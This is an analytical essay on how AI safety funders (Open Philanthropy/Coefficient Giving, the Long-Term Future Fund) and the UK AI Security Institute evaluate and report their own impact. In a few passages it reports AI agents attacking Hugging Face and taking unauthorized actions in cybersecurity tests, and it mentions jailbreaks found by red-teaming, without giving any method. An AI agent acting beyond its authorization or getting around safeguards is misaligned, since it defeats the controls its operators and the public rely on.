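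Berger's main example is MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. It received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students. It now trains about 100 people at a time and says that most of its alumni work in the field. Berger uses it to show that "early bets compound", but one success can't establish that. He chose MATS because it worked, and he does not say how many similar grants went to projects that stayed small or folded.

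The 2024 review also cites other signs of progress, such as a best-paper award for a MATS graduate and praise in the New York Times for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development. These show that other people respect the grantees. The use of the benchmarks by governments and developers is better evidence, because it is a change outside the organizations Open Philanthropy funded. Berger and Oehlsen list many more kinds of valuable work, but introduce the list with the phrase "some of which" the organization has funded, so readers can't tell which results to attribute to it.

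Coefficient Giving probably has better evidence than it publishes. According to Berger, its staff make predictions about the main outcomes of grants they approve, and keep track of them. None of the three reviews includes a table comparing those predictions with what happened. Such a table would show whether the grantmakers can predict what their grants will achieve, and it could leave out the grantees' names.

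The organization used to be more open. Cotra recalled an early plan to publish the grants it had turned down, with reasons, and a blog post about the strengths and weaknesses of its first two programme officers. It gave up such practices partly because they were, in her words, "absolutely insane", and later because it had enemies looking for embarrassing material. Its public grants database has also become less complete, since it generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors gave about 15% of the funds in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025.

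### The OpenAI grant in hindsight

Open Philanthropy's most disputed AI grant was $30 million over three years from 2017 to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the money mattered less than Karnofsky's role at OpenAI. He would join the board, visit about once a week, and oversee safety and governance work jointly with another director. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, more so than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It wanted influence there before that happened.

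Unusually, it also published the questions by which it meant to judge the grant:

- Had the partnership changed what OpenAI did, or what Open Philanthropy thought?
- Was OpenAI still among the few leading AI research groups?
- How far did the two organizations' leaders agree about the risks?

Open Philanthropy planned to review its grant to OpenAI informally every year and in more depth after three years. In the deeper review, it would assess whether OpenAI had become a force for reducing risk, or was at least moving that way with Open Philanthropy's help. The grant page doesn't include findings from any of these reviews.

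OpenAI became at least as important as Open Philanthropy expected, which was hard to predict in 2017. Critics think OpenAI sped up AI development and left the world less time to prepare, and that Open Philanthropy's $30 million may have helped it do so. Karnofsky has accepted that faster progress is bad in this respect, but thinks OpenAI has also done good things and set some important precedents.

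Moskovitz defended the grant in comments on a forum for effective altruists. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". After looking at messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he thought OpenAI would probably have raised money and created its for-profit company somewhat earlier than 2019 without the grant. Its original backers, who had pledged up to $1 billion, might also have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed AI progress, and doubted it had sped progress up.

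One critic replied that AI research is unpredictable, so extra money might have paid for the experiment that made OpenAI attractive to investors. Another thought that OpenAI would not have given up a board seat cheaply if it had other options. Moskovitz answered that early investors commonly get board seats, and that Sam Altman had presented the grant as an invitation with "no worries if not". Moskovitz had also served on the board of Vicarious, another AI company, and had seen it raise money with an exciting story and modest technical milestones.

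His argument is plausible, and most self-evaluations lack this kind of counterfactual reasoning. But the less the money mattered to OpenAI, the more the case for the grant depends on the board seat. Moskovitz could say only that Karnofsky had used the seat to make room for safety and governance concerns and encourage other leaders to think about them. He was not sure what he could legally disclose, and noted that a single director's influence is hard to establish anyway. So Open Philanthropy's first question, about concrete differences in what OpenAI did, has no public answer that an outsider could check.

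### Funders, grantees and their families

The same grant involved several personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky later gave up the board seat because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Leaving the board ended his part in the oversight that was the grant's main purpose.

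In a footnote to the 2026 letter, Berger discloses that his wife joined MATS, the programme he praises in the main text, as a research manager in December 2025. Open Philanthropy first funded MATS six years earlier, so her job cannot explain the original grant. It does matter for renewals and for how readers take his praise. Berger was right to disclose it, but he does not say whether he now stays out of decisions about MATS.

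The donors have financial ties as well. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the stake was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved it into a non-profit vehicle so that any large profit would go to philanthropy. Tuna said this would "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple will not get richer from those shares if Anthropic succeeds, but their charitable budget might grow, and that budget pays for research and advocacy that affect Anthropic and its competitors. They own no stake in OpenAI.

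This link has become more visible since the March 2026 letter. In *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the Against Malaria Foundation announced that funding for bed nets may also benefit if AI companies prosper. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next large increase in safety funding depends on two AI companies going public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Moskovitz's wealth is heavily exposed to AI and asked what would happen to safety funding if AI companies' valuations crashed.

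Berger has answered complaints about Open Philanthropy's influence by saying that its grantees disagree profoundly with one another. Berger and Oehlsen cite two groups it had funded, one of which found that AI models could help untrained people develop pathogens while the other found no substantial increase in the risk of an attack. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy does not dictate conclusions, but it is less reassuring about subjects on which a grantee might hesitate to offend its donors.

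Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Stan reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main donors had put a large stake in an OpenAI competitor into a charitable vehicle. Outsiders may therefore worry that Redwood was biased, a concern that an investigator with a different funder would not have to answer, though the funding is not evidence that Redwood's findings were biased.

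## The Long-Term Future Fund: checking grants one by one

Coefficient Giving publishes little about individual grants, so outsiders can seldom compare their results with what it hoped for. The Long-Term Future Fund, a much smaller funder, once published enough to allow that comparison. It opened in 2017 and was part of EA Funds, which pools and distributes donations from people interested in effective altruism. It concentrated on risks from advanced AI and pandemics, and many of its grants paid one person for some months of study or research. Its managers had other jobs, and in late 2020 the fund described all five as volunteers.

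The Long-Term Future Fund gave most of its first two rounds of grants to established organizations, with little explanation. In late 2018 a new team began making smaller, more speculative grants and publishing its reasons for each one.

### Reasons and doubts in the 2019 reports

EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the report on the spring round, covers $875,150 in grants to 21 recipients. The managers voted separately and then discussed the applications, and the manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote it up.

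Some write-ups give too little detail to test. Matt Wage explained a $40,000 grant in two sentences. Alex Zhu justified three grants of $30,000 in almost identical words, saying that the research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to the applicant. He said MIRI's researchers would assess the work, but didn't say what a good result would look like.

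Oliver Habryka, who worked on LessWrong, wrote far more and included his doubts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, had asked for $150,000, and he recommended only $70,000 because nobody worked on it full time. He backed Alex Turner, a doctoral student, because of how Turner had taught himself the subject. He thought Turner's research topic was very unlikely to solve the core problems, but he was relying on other researchers who liked it. Years later, a reader can check whether Metaculus found a full-time leader and whether Turner's topic produced useful results.

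In the report on the next round, EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), Habryka estimated very roughly that the round's 13 grants, worth $415,697, were about 25% less cost-effective than the previous ones. He said that he could choose only among the people who applied, and that he often backed a project because it was the only one of its kind.

The managers disclosed many personal ties to grantees, so readers could at least discount the praise. In April Habryka recommended $20,000 for a housemate. He also recommended $150,000, the largest grant of the round, for the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning and was technically his employer. One of Zhu's three grantees had founded a company with him, and three of Zhu's four write-ups in August concerned friends or people he had lived with.

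### One grant from hope to result

Robert Miles received $39,000 in April 2019 to make videos about AI alignment. In his application he said he wanted to show technically minded young people that AI safety was a real field with fascinating open problems. He also wanted to give researchers clear explanations they could share, and to motivate himself to become a researcher.

Habryka knew of nobody else in the field who had put as much effort as Miles into learning to make videos. The videos on Miles's own YouTube channel averaged about 20,000 views. Habryka liked that Miles was trying to interest future researchers rather than simply attract the largest possible audience. He was "pretty confident" in the grant, but set no target for it.

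Two years later, Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* found that Miles had made nine videos since the grant, with an average of 107,000 views. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year. (Dividing two $39,000 grants by 963,000 views gives closer to 8 cents.) Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the fund deserved only part of the credit. Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap, and rated the grant "more successful than expected".

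The audience for each video had grown fivefold, but Habryka had hoped the videos would produce researchers. Sempere acknowledged that what mattered most was probably whether they produced researchers, donors or some broader change, and that this was hard to measure, but he still gave the high rating. He also didn't estimate how many videos Miles would have made without the money, although Miles already had a channel and paying supporters. A survey asking new safety researchers what first drew them to the subject would have been a better test of Habryka's hope.

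### Sempere's results

Sempere reviewed grants from November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He worked mostly alone and briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each name. He aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

Sempere had an indirect connection to the fund, because Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the review, had received $70,000 in the April round. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest, and Gooen's was presumably one of them. Sempere sorted the other 23 grants as follows.

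| Result | Money | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | $178,500 (22%) | 6 (26%) |
| As successful as expected | $147,250 (18%) | 5 (22%) |
| Less successful than hoped | $80,000 (10%) | 3 (13%) |
| Unsuccessful | $110,000 (14%) | 3 (13%) |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 (36%) | 6 (26%) |
| All grants reviewed | $803,650 | 23 |

If the top two categories count as successes, 11 grants succeeded. The success rate depends heavily on the six grants that Sempere could find very little about.

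| Treatment of the six unknown grants | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| Counted as failures | 11 of 23 (48%) | 41% |
| Counted as successes | 17 of 23 (74%) | 76% |

The gap is wider when measured in dollars than in number of grants because the unknown grants were larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the rest. Donors therefore knew least about some of the fund's largest grants.

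Sempere at first assumed that projects with no trace online had failed. When he followed up on some of them, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Counting all six as failures is therefore too harsh. But leaving them out is probably too generous, because it assumes that they succeeded as often as the others, and people with good results have more reason to publish. If two of the six succeeded, the rate would be 13 of 23, or 57%.

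Sempere reported "a 30 to 40% success rate" without showing the calculation. His table gives 48% by number of grants and 41% by money. Including the five excluded grants in the total, with none counted as successes, would lower these rates to 39% and 33%, which fits his range, but he doesn't say he did this.

His most useful finding for a grantmaker was that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. A collaborator who had read the full review found few surprises in it, and thought regular readers of the two forums could have guessed most of the ratings. This suggests that a funder could predict a grant's results fairly well from the applicant's past work. But a funder who strictly required such past work would turn away newcomers who can't afford to work unpaid until they have something to show.

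### Were 11 successes too few or too many?

One commenter asked whose expectations a grant had to meet. Sempere answered that he judged whether each grant achieved the purpose in the managers' rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. A workshop that took place as planned could therefore get the same rating as a research project that changed the field, so his categories don't show whether one successful grant did more good than another.

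Sempere found the fund's success rate "intuitively disappointing", though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Another commenter's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. The reasoning is that if a few grants produce most of the good, a funder who rarely fails is probably turning down the strange projects that might do best. Sempere replied that failures are a good sign only in special cases, such as when safe projects are worth far less than the average gamble. Otherwise, he argued, a grantee who fails repeatedly is probably a poor choice.

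The review can't settle this. The same commenter pointed out that its figures are compatible with a single grant having produced 99% of the impact, perhaps even one that fell short of its aims. Sempere agreed that ignoring the total value was one of the weaker parts of his review.

Others wanted a comparison with other funders, since a success rate means little without one. One reader noticed that among the 17 grants with known results, about as many beat expectations as fell short, and took this as a sign that the managers had judged the applicants' chances well. That inference is reasonable, but it holds only if the grants with unknown results turned out much like those 17.

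### Why most of the evaluations stayed private

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grantee and showed the document to some of the fund's managers, who found it at least somewhat useful. He published only two of the assessments. He expected some grantees to find a public evaluation stressful or unfair, and worried that a negative one might lead others to treat them poorly. Most grantees had taken risky bets in good faith. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake would mainly hurt the person it was about.

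This was a considerate decision. A research organization can answer a hostile review, as Redwood and Conjecture did, but someone who spent a $20,000 grant on a year of unsuccessful study may find the review at the top of the search results for their name. Removing names would have helped little, because the fund had already published each grant's recipient, amount and purpose.

As a result, readers can't check 21 of the 23 ratings. Both published examples are successes, so readers can't see what Sempere counted as a failure, and researchers can't learn which ideas led to nothing. He might have been able to publish more examples by asking every grantee for permission, and at least one 2019 grantee offered it in the comments.

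The other published case shows the kind of detail readers may be missing from the unpublished ones. Habryka had recommended $50,000 for Kocherga, a Moscow meeting place for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. He said it was financially self-sustaining and attracted roughly 100 people a week. Its organizer, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, later told Sempere that the grant had kept it running until 2020, after which it became financially independent. By then it had moved online and had 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere rated the grant "as successful as expected", based largely on Matyuhin's account.

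Habryka seems to have overestimated Kocherga's finances, and attendance had barely changed. Habryka also hoped the grant would bring more Russian talent and ideas to the rest of the field, but Sempere gives no evidence about that. Anyone can raise these objections because Habryka's reasoning and Sempere's assessment are both public.

### What the managers said about the fund

Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had done such a review before. EA Funds' executive director welcomed it, and someone speaking for the organization suggested paying $2,000 for any future evaluation that forum readers rated highly enough, whatever it found. But by then the fund was growing too fast for its managers to keep up.

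Asya Bergal joined the fund in 2020 and became its chair in February 2021. She replaced its three application rounds a year with applications at any time. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) reports that the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. Grants equaled 16% of applications in 2020 and 30% in the later period. The applicants may have improved, or the managers may have lowered their standards. Bergal had no particular reason to think that the grants had become worse, but she cites no review of their results.

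Bergal was much more critical of the fund's service to applicants. The median applicant waited 29 days for an answer between January 2022 and April 2023, but the all-time average was 54 days because a few people waited very long. The managers typically gave the fund three to ten hours a week and had no formal manager to hold them to deadlines. The collapse of FTX also brought more applicants. Bergal accepted "a fair share of the blame" because she had pushed for rolling applications. Most applications now had only one manager examining them, with Bergal giving a second opinion. She thought the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

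She risked less by making these admissions than someone who was staying would have. EA Funds explained at the time that she was stepping down as part of an effort to separate the fund from Open Philanthropy, where she also worked. But the admissions are specific and include numbers that applicants could compare with their own experience. She added a section on the fund's impact only after readers of a draft thought she sounded negative about the fund overall. In that section she names seven "great" grants, including those to Miles and MATS, but doesn't describe any that failed.

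In a comment under Bergal's post, a former manager said they had left the fund for lack of time. They did not return because they had doubts about a system that moved money mainly "within existing social circles" with little supervision. Bergal had not raised this concern, but the 2019 disclosures show that it had some basis.

### From named grants to fictional ones

Because the managers were overwhelmed with applications, Bergal also stopped requiring detailed reports, and she let grantees opt out of public reporting. She thought this gave the fund access to better opportunities, and she considered making more good grants more important than teaching the community how grantmakers think. But the change also removed the written statements of what the fund hoped grants would achieve, which Sempere had needed for his comparison.

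The fund kept publishing lists of grants and some explanations. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) covered 327 grants over 16 months, and 52 grantees, who had received a total of $1.41 million, asked to be left out. The next report, *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), had longer write-ups of a few highlighted grants, but left out 13 grantees at their request and withheld the names of 25 more. The fund may not always have had its reasoning in a form it could publish. In a comment on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, someone familiar with the process guessed that managers made explicit numerical estimates for only 5 to 20% of grants.

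In August 2023, while it was raising money, the fund also tried to show donors what an additional dollar would pay for. It would pay for the marginal grant, the one that the fund would otherwise have narrowly rejected, though people often assume that their donation will pay for a charity's average work, or even its best. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* described invented but representative projects that the fund might support at various levels of funding. *The grant decision boundary* later described applications that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected.

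This is more useful than Bergal's list of great grants to someone deciding whether to donate, and it also protects applicants. But because the grantees are fictional, nobody can check two years later how their grants turned out.

In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023), Linchuan Zhang, another manager, warned donors against looking for neglected projects on their own. Zhang argued that if a fairly well-known project has no funding, other grantmakers have quite possibly examined and rejected it, sometimes for sensitive reasons they can't publish. A newcomer who picks from the remaining projects will tend to get the weaker applicants. This is plausible, and it implies that Sempere's public searches could have missed the most important facts about a grantee. It is also a convenient argument for an established fund, because donors who accept it must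 trust rejections they cannot examine.

Giving What We Can, an outside group that advises donors, evaluated the fund in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023). Its researchers recommended the fund, citing strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. They also asked the fund to make decisions faster and to keep more and better records of why it made grants. They spent about ten working days on each organization, including planning and correspondence, and reported on how the fund chose projects but not on what the projects had achieved.

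### Closure in 2026

The delays continued. In *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*, published in spring 2026, the new director of EA Funds admitted that some applicants "have waited too long for decisions". He concluded that each fund needed a full-time leader and was recruiting one for the Long-Term Future Fund.

That August its managers closed it instead. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Other funders now made many similar grants, and the managers had found work they considered more valuable. He also wrote that some of the grants he was most excited about were legally complicated for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, and that he had begun to consider only grants that suited the Centre. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to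 existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

Parikh did not want the new team to inherit the old name, because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. By the same reasoning, Sempere's results were already a poor guide to the fund by 2023, because most of the managers who had chosen the grants he evaluated had left.

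Over its lifetime the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Sempere's 23 are less than 3% of them. EA Funds calls the old fund "highly impactful", but neither Parikh's announcement nor the one for the new fund includes a count of how the other grants turned out.

The successor has a full-time head and has promised quarterly reports that explain representative grants and assess impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. It warns donors that most of its grants will achieve little or nothing, and that an occasional great success has to make up for the rest. Readers will be able to test that only if the reports describe how much each success achieved as well as how many there were. Giving What We Can's researchers said in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that they could not apply their old recommendation to a new team, and that EA Funds had agreed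 to a new evaluation in early 2027.

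## Progress reports by government AI safety institutes

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI, with an initial £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025, both abbreviated as AISI. Its staff test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Companies let AISI test their models voluntarily. It is not a regulator and does not decide whether a company may release a model.

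AISI's claims have had more public scrutiny than most in this field because members of parliament can question the minister in charge, though ministers have often declined to answer. This scrutiny makes it harder for a government body to stop explaining its decisions, as the Long-Term Future Fund, a private fund, did when its managers ran short of time.

### What AISI counted

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired first the taskforce and then AISI, wrote four progress reports in nine months, which he compared to the updates start-ups send their investors. In the first, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate the risks of the most capable models, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the responsible department employed one researcher in the field, who had three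 years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years' combined experience. Hogarth wrote that, if this was the metric, the government's capacity had grown by an order of magnitude.

In the second report, seven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at 150 years. Hogarth wrote that he had promised in the first report to hold the taskforce accountable by this number, but he had only suggested it as a possible measure, after it had already risen. In the third report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) called the total "our core KPI" (key performance indicator), but it had reached only 168. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he gave the number of technical researchers instead, without explaining the change.

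Total years of staff experience was a poor measure. AISI could have reached 150 years by hiring fifty people with three years each, whether or not they could design a useful test. But Hogarth dropped the figure in the first report after its growth slowed, when readers would most have wanted an explanation.

Two longer reviews followed. *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, 2024), by AISI's director and its chief technology officer, covered the period since the government launched the institute at the Bletchley Park summit. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by a later director, listed ten achievements. The table shows what the six documents cite as evidence of progress.

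| Report | Staff | Models tested | Access before release | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, September 2023 | More than 50 years' combined experience | None | Companies had promised it | None |
| Second, October 2023 | 150 years | None | Taskforce still working to secure it | Support for a new supercomputer |
| Third, February 2024 | 168 years; 23 technical researchers | No number | Testing had begun | None |
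| Fourth, May 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers | No total | At least one model | Inspect, free software for testing models |
| First-year review, November 2024 | No number | 16 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies cooperating | Dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect |
| 2025 review, December 2025 | No number | More than 30 since 2023 | Closer cooperation with several developers | ControlArena and other testing software |

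Hogarth set one clear target in February 2024, which was to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. Ilott and Leung wrote only weeks before that deadline but did not say how many AISI had. The AI Security Institute claims more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year on an undated recruitment page, so it eventually passed the target, but the reviews do not show whether it did so on time.

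Most entries in the table are outputs. The best evidence of an outcome is the adoption of Inspect, which other governments and some leading developers chose to use though they could have written their own software. AISI also staffed an international scientific report on AI risk and published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, of how AI persuades people. Some of the other claims are weaker. Hogarth wrote in October 2023 that the taskforce's "research team and partners" had published hundreds of papers at top conferences. The taskforce was then 18 weeks old, so nearly all of these papers must have come from the researchers' earlier jobs or the partners' own work.

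All four progress reports and the first-year review also invite readers to apply for jobs. Hogarth admitted that his hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join, since the government could not match what companies pay. That may be why he praised his staff at length but, in May 2024, left readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome". Other governments were setting up their own institutes at the time and could have learned from the details. Beaumont lists ten achievements and no failures.

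### The dispute over early access

Testing a model before release is more useful than testing it afterwards, because the developer can still fix problems before the public has it. In September 2023 Hogarth wrote that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had "already committed" to deep access. In October he was still working with them to secure it. In November, governments and leading developers at Bletchley Park agreed on a plan that included testing both before and after release, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing of*.

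On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology, asked the minister, Michelle Donelan, whether AISI had received the new models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had changed them when AISI asked. Donelan replied that AISI was testing models before and after release, according to *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), republished on the website Parallel Parliament. She would not name the models, because the information was commercially sensitive. Her only answer about changes was that "where risks are found, we expect relevant action to be taken".

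Two days later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The AI Safety Newsletter added that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving AISI time to test it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

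It is hard to know how accurate Politico's report was, because a company sharing an unreleased model with AISI would have had commercial reasons not to say so. In his fourth report, a month later, Hogarth wrote that AISI had tested a frontier model before its release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. One confirmed test is consistent with Politico's account, but also with a more cooperative arrangement that AISI could not yet discuss.

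The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) is the most useful external review from this period. The committee praised the researchers AISI had hired and its influence on British policy. It also warned that if the reports about access were true, they would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to increase public trust. It asked the government to publish:

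- which models AISI had tested before release, how, and with what findings
- whether the developers had changed anything as a result
- whether any developer had refused a change that AISI requested
- which models AISI could not get, with the names of any companies that had refused and their reasons.

This is close to an ideal list of outcomes for a body like AISI. The government replied in January 2025, after a general election had brought a new party to power. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the government promised to give AISI a basis in law and was still working on agreements with developers for testing before and after release.

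By then there was good evidence that access had improved. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart had published results from joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. So two of the three companies in Politico's report were sharing at least some unreleased models by the end of the year.

Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to Gemini 3, but ministers have remained secretive about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta did the same with their latest models. Asked about this in a written question in January 2026, one minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The secrecy may be justified, since a company might share less if it expected publicity. But AISI's published figure of more than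 30 models tested includes models that were already on sale. None of its reviews gives the share tested before release, which would show whether companies kept their promise.

As early as February 2024, a House of Lords committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI*, recommended stronger governance and transparency at AISI and its parent department, as part of its advice on preventing companies from capturing their regulators. AISI faces this risk because it depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

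### Did testing change what companies did?

In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government said it hoped AISI's tests would serve as an early warning system and that developers would act when governments identified a risk. Hogarth's reports give no example of a developer doing so, and neither do Ilott and Leung. In May 2024 Hogarth reported that even basic "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) worked on the models AISI had tested, but he did not say whether the developers had fixed anything.

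The best example in AISI's own reviews of testing that led to fixes comes from Beaumont. In 2025 AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on biosecurity "red-teaming", in which testers act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping someone with a biological weapon. They found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. Beaumont writes that AISI "helped fix critical vulnerabilities" and that working with developers led to "concrete mitigations".

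If he is right, this is the kind of outcome the committee asked about. But he does not say how many of the vulnerabilities the companies fixed, how long the fixes took, or whether either company delayed a release. He also mentions a project with the security company Grey Swan that found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). He does not say how serious these were or what happened to them, so this example is less informative despite the larger number.

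AISI's counterfactual impact is even harder to judge, because OpenAI and Anthropic could have found some of the same jailbreaks themselves. The case that AISI is irreplaceable is strongest for tests that require secret knowledge, for example about weapons, which the government cannot share with a company. Ilott and Leung explain that AISI can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. Outsiders therefore know least about the tests that rely on secret knowledge.

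American officials obtained a more visible change in June 2026. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and related headlines, the US government said that a jailbreak made Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models a risk, and temporarily restricted their export. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, but suggested that the problem was only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered officials more early access. The finding changed both a release and the safeguards, but the US government had the power to keep the models off foreign markets, and AISI has no comparable power.

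### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how data and AI affect society, doubted that testing would be enough even with full access. *Safety first?* argues that outside testers can usually observe only how a model behaves. Without knowing what data the developer trained it on, they can't easily tell whether it has abilities nobody has thought to test for, or whether the developer could have prevented a problem earlier. Many evaluators told the institute that current tests suit companies, which care most about performance and embarrassing failures, better than they suit regulators or the public.

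It also objected to judging a model in isolation. In Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, it called laboratory tests valuable but said they "don't provide the full story", because the same model can be safe in one setting and harmful in another. In its view, a voluntary system makes these problems worse because the companies decide what testers may see.

AISI had conceded a good deal of this already. The government warned in 2023 that tests might miss some of a model's abilities, and said AISI would never declare a model safe. Hogarth wrote in May 2024 that many risks would come from how people used a model and not from the model itself, and announced a programme to help society cope with them. Ilott and Leung described three kinds of test that AISI uses together:

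1. Automated tests put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick estimate of what it can do.
2. Experts on a particular threat question the model in depth, using realistic scenarios.
3. In "human uplift" studies, novices or students attempt potentially harmful tasks with the help of AI, and AISI measures whether it makes them more successful.

The uplift studies partly answer the objection about isolation, since they measure what people achieve with a model, but they don't address AISI's lack of power. Ilott and Leung relied on the government's promise of legislation for that, calling it a "critical step" towards giving AISI "the power and independence required". This implies that AISI did not yet have enough of either.

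There was still no law almost two years later. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a minister, asked about compulsory testing, said the government would bring forward AI legislation. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the AI minister was defending the voluntary system and said only that he did not rule out a law. AISI had just reported that AI agents took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests. Beaumont's review does not mention the promised legislation.

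### From "safety" to "security"

The government changed AISI's name on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, a minister explained the new priorities to Parliament in a statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2025). AISI would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise and test models from any country. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, which oversees policing. Ministers said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

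This removed part of the original plan. One of the four testing priorities the government listed in 2023 was the effects of AI on society, including biased outputs, discrimination and harm to democracy. AISI could have reported what it had learned about bias before it stopped studying it, or explained who would take over the subject. Beaumont describes the change as "a clearer, more focused remit" and counts it in AISI's favor, without saying what AISI gave up.

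The remit narrowed less than the new name suggests. AISI published its persuasion study after the change and agreed to work with Google DeepMind on the emotional and economic effects of AI. In June 2026 it released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. All of this work would have fitted the 2023 plan.

AISI's founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI could check its progress on this goal, vague as it sounds, by publishing forecasts and reviewing them later, as MIRI's Scott Garrabrant set out to do in 2018. In October 2023, Hogarth forecast that a handful of companies would finish training models in the first half of 2024 that could bring another significant jump in ability, but neither he nor his successors revisited the forecast.

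AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Beaumont puts first among the achievements of 2025, is the closest thing to a test of AISI's mission. It uses two years of results to show how quickly models have improved in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and programming. A minister who reads it should be less surprised by the next model. Beaumont doesn't say whether AISI had expected the improvement it measured, or name a decision that a minister made differently because of the report. He does say that AISI ran exercises to prepare officials for a crisis. These may matter more than the report, but their value will be clear only if a crisis comes.

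### The American institute and the new limits on access

Under President Biden, the United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within the Department of Commerce. In April 2024 the US and UK governments agreed that their institutes would work together on testing, and by November the institutes had carried out several joint exercises. Both institutes produced the published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Those results are about the companies' models, so they reveal little about how well either institute works.

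A change of government affected the two institutes differently. AISI began under a Conservative government, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it and promised to strengthen it. In the United States, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a turn away from regulation and towards helping American companies innovate. Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other, but the American government also changed what it wanted from its allies.

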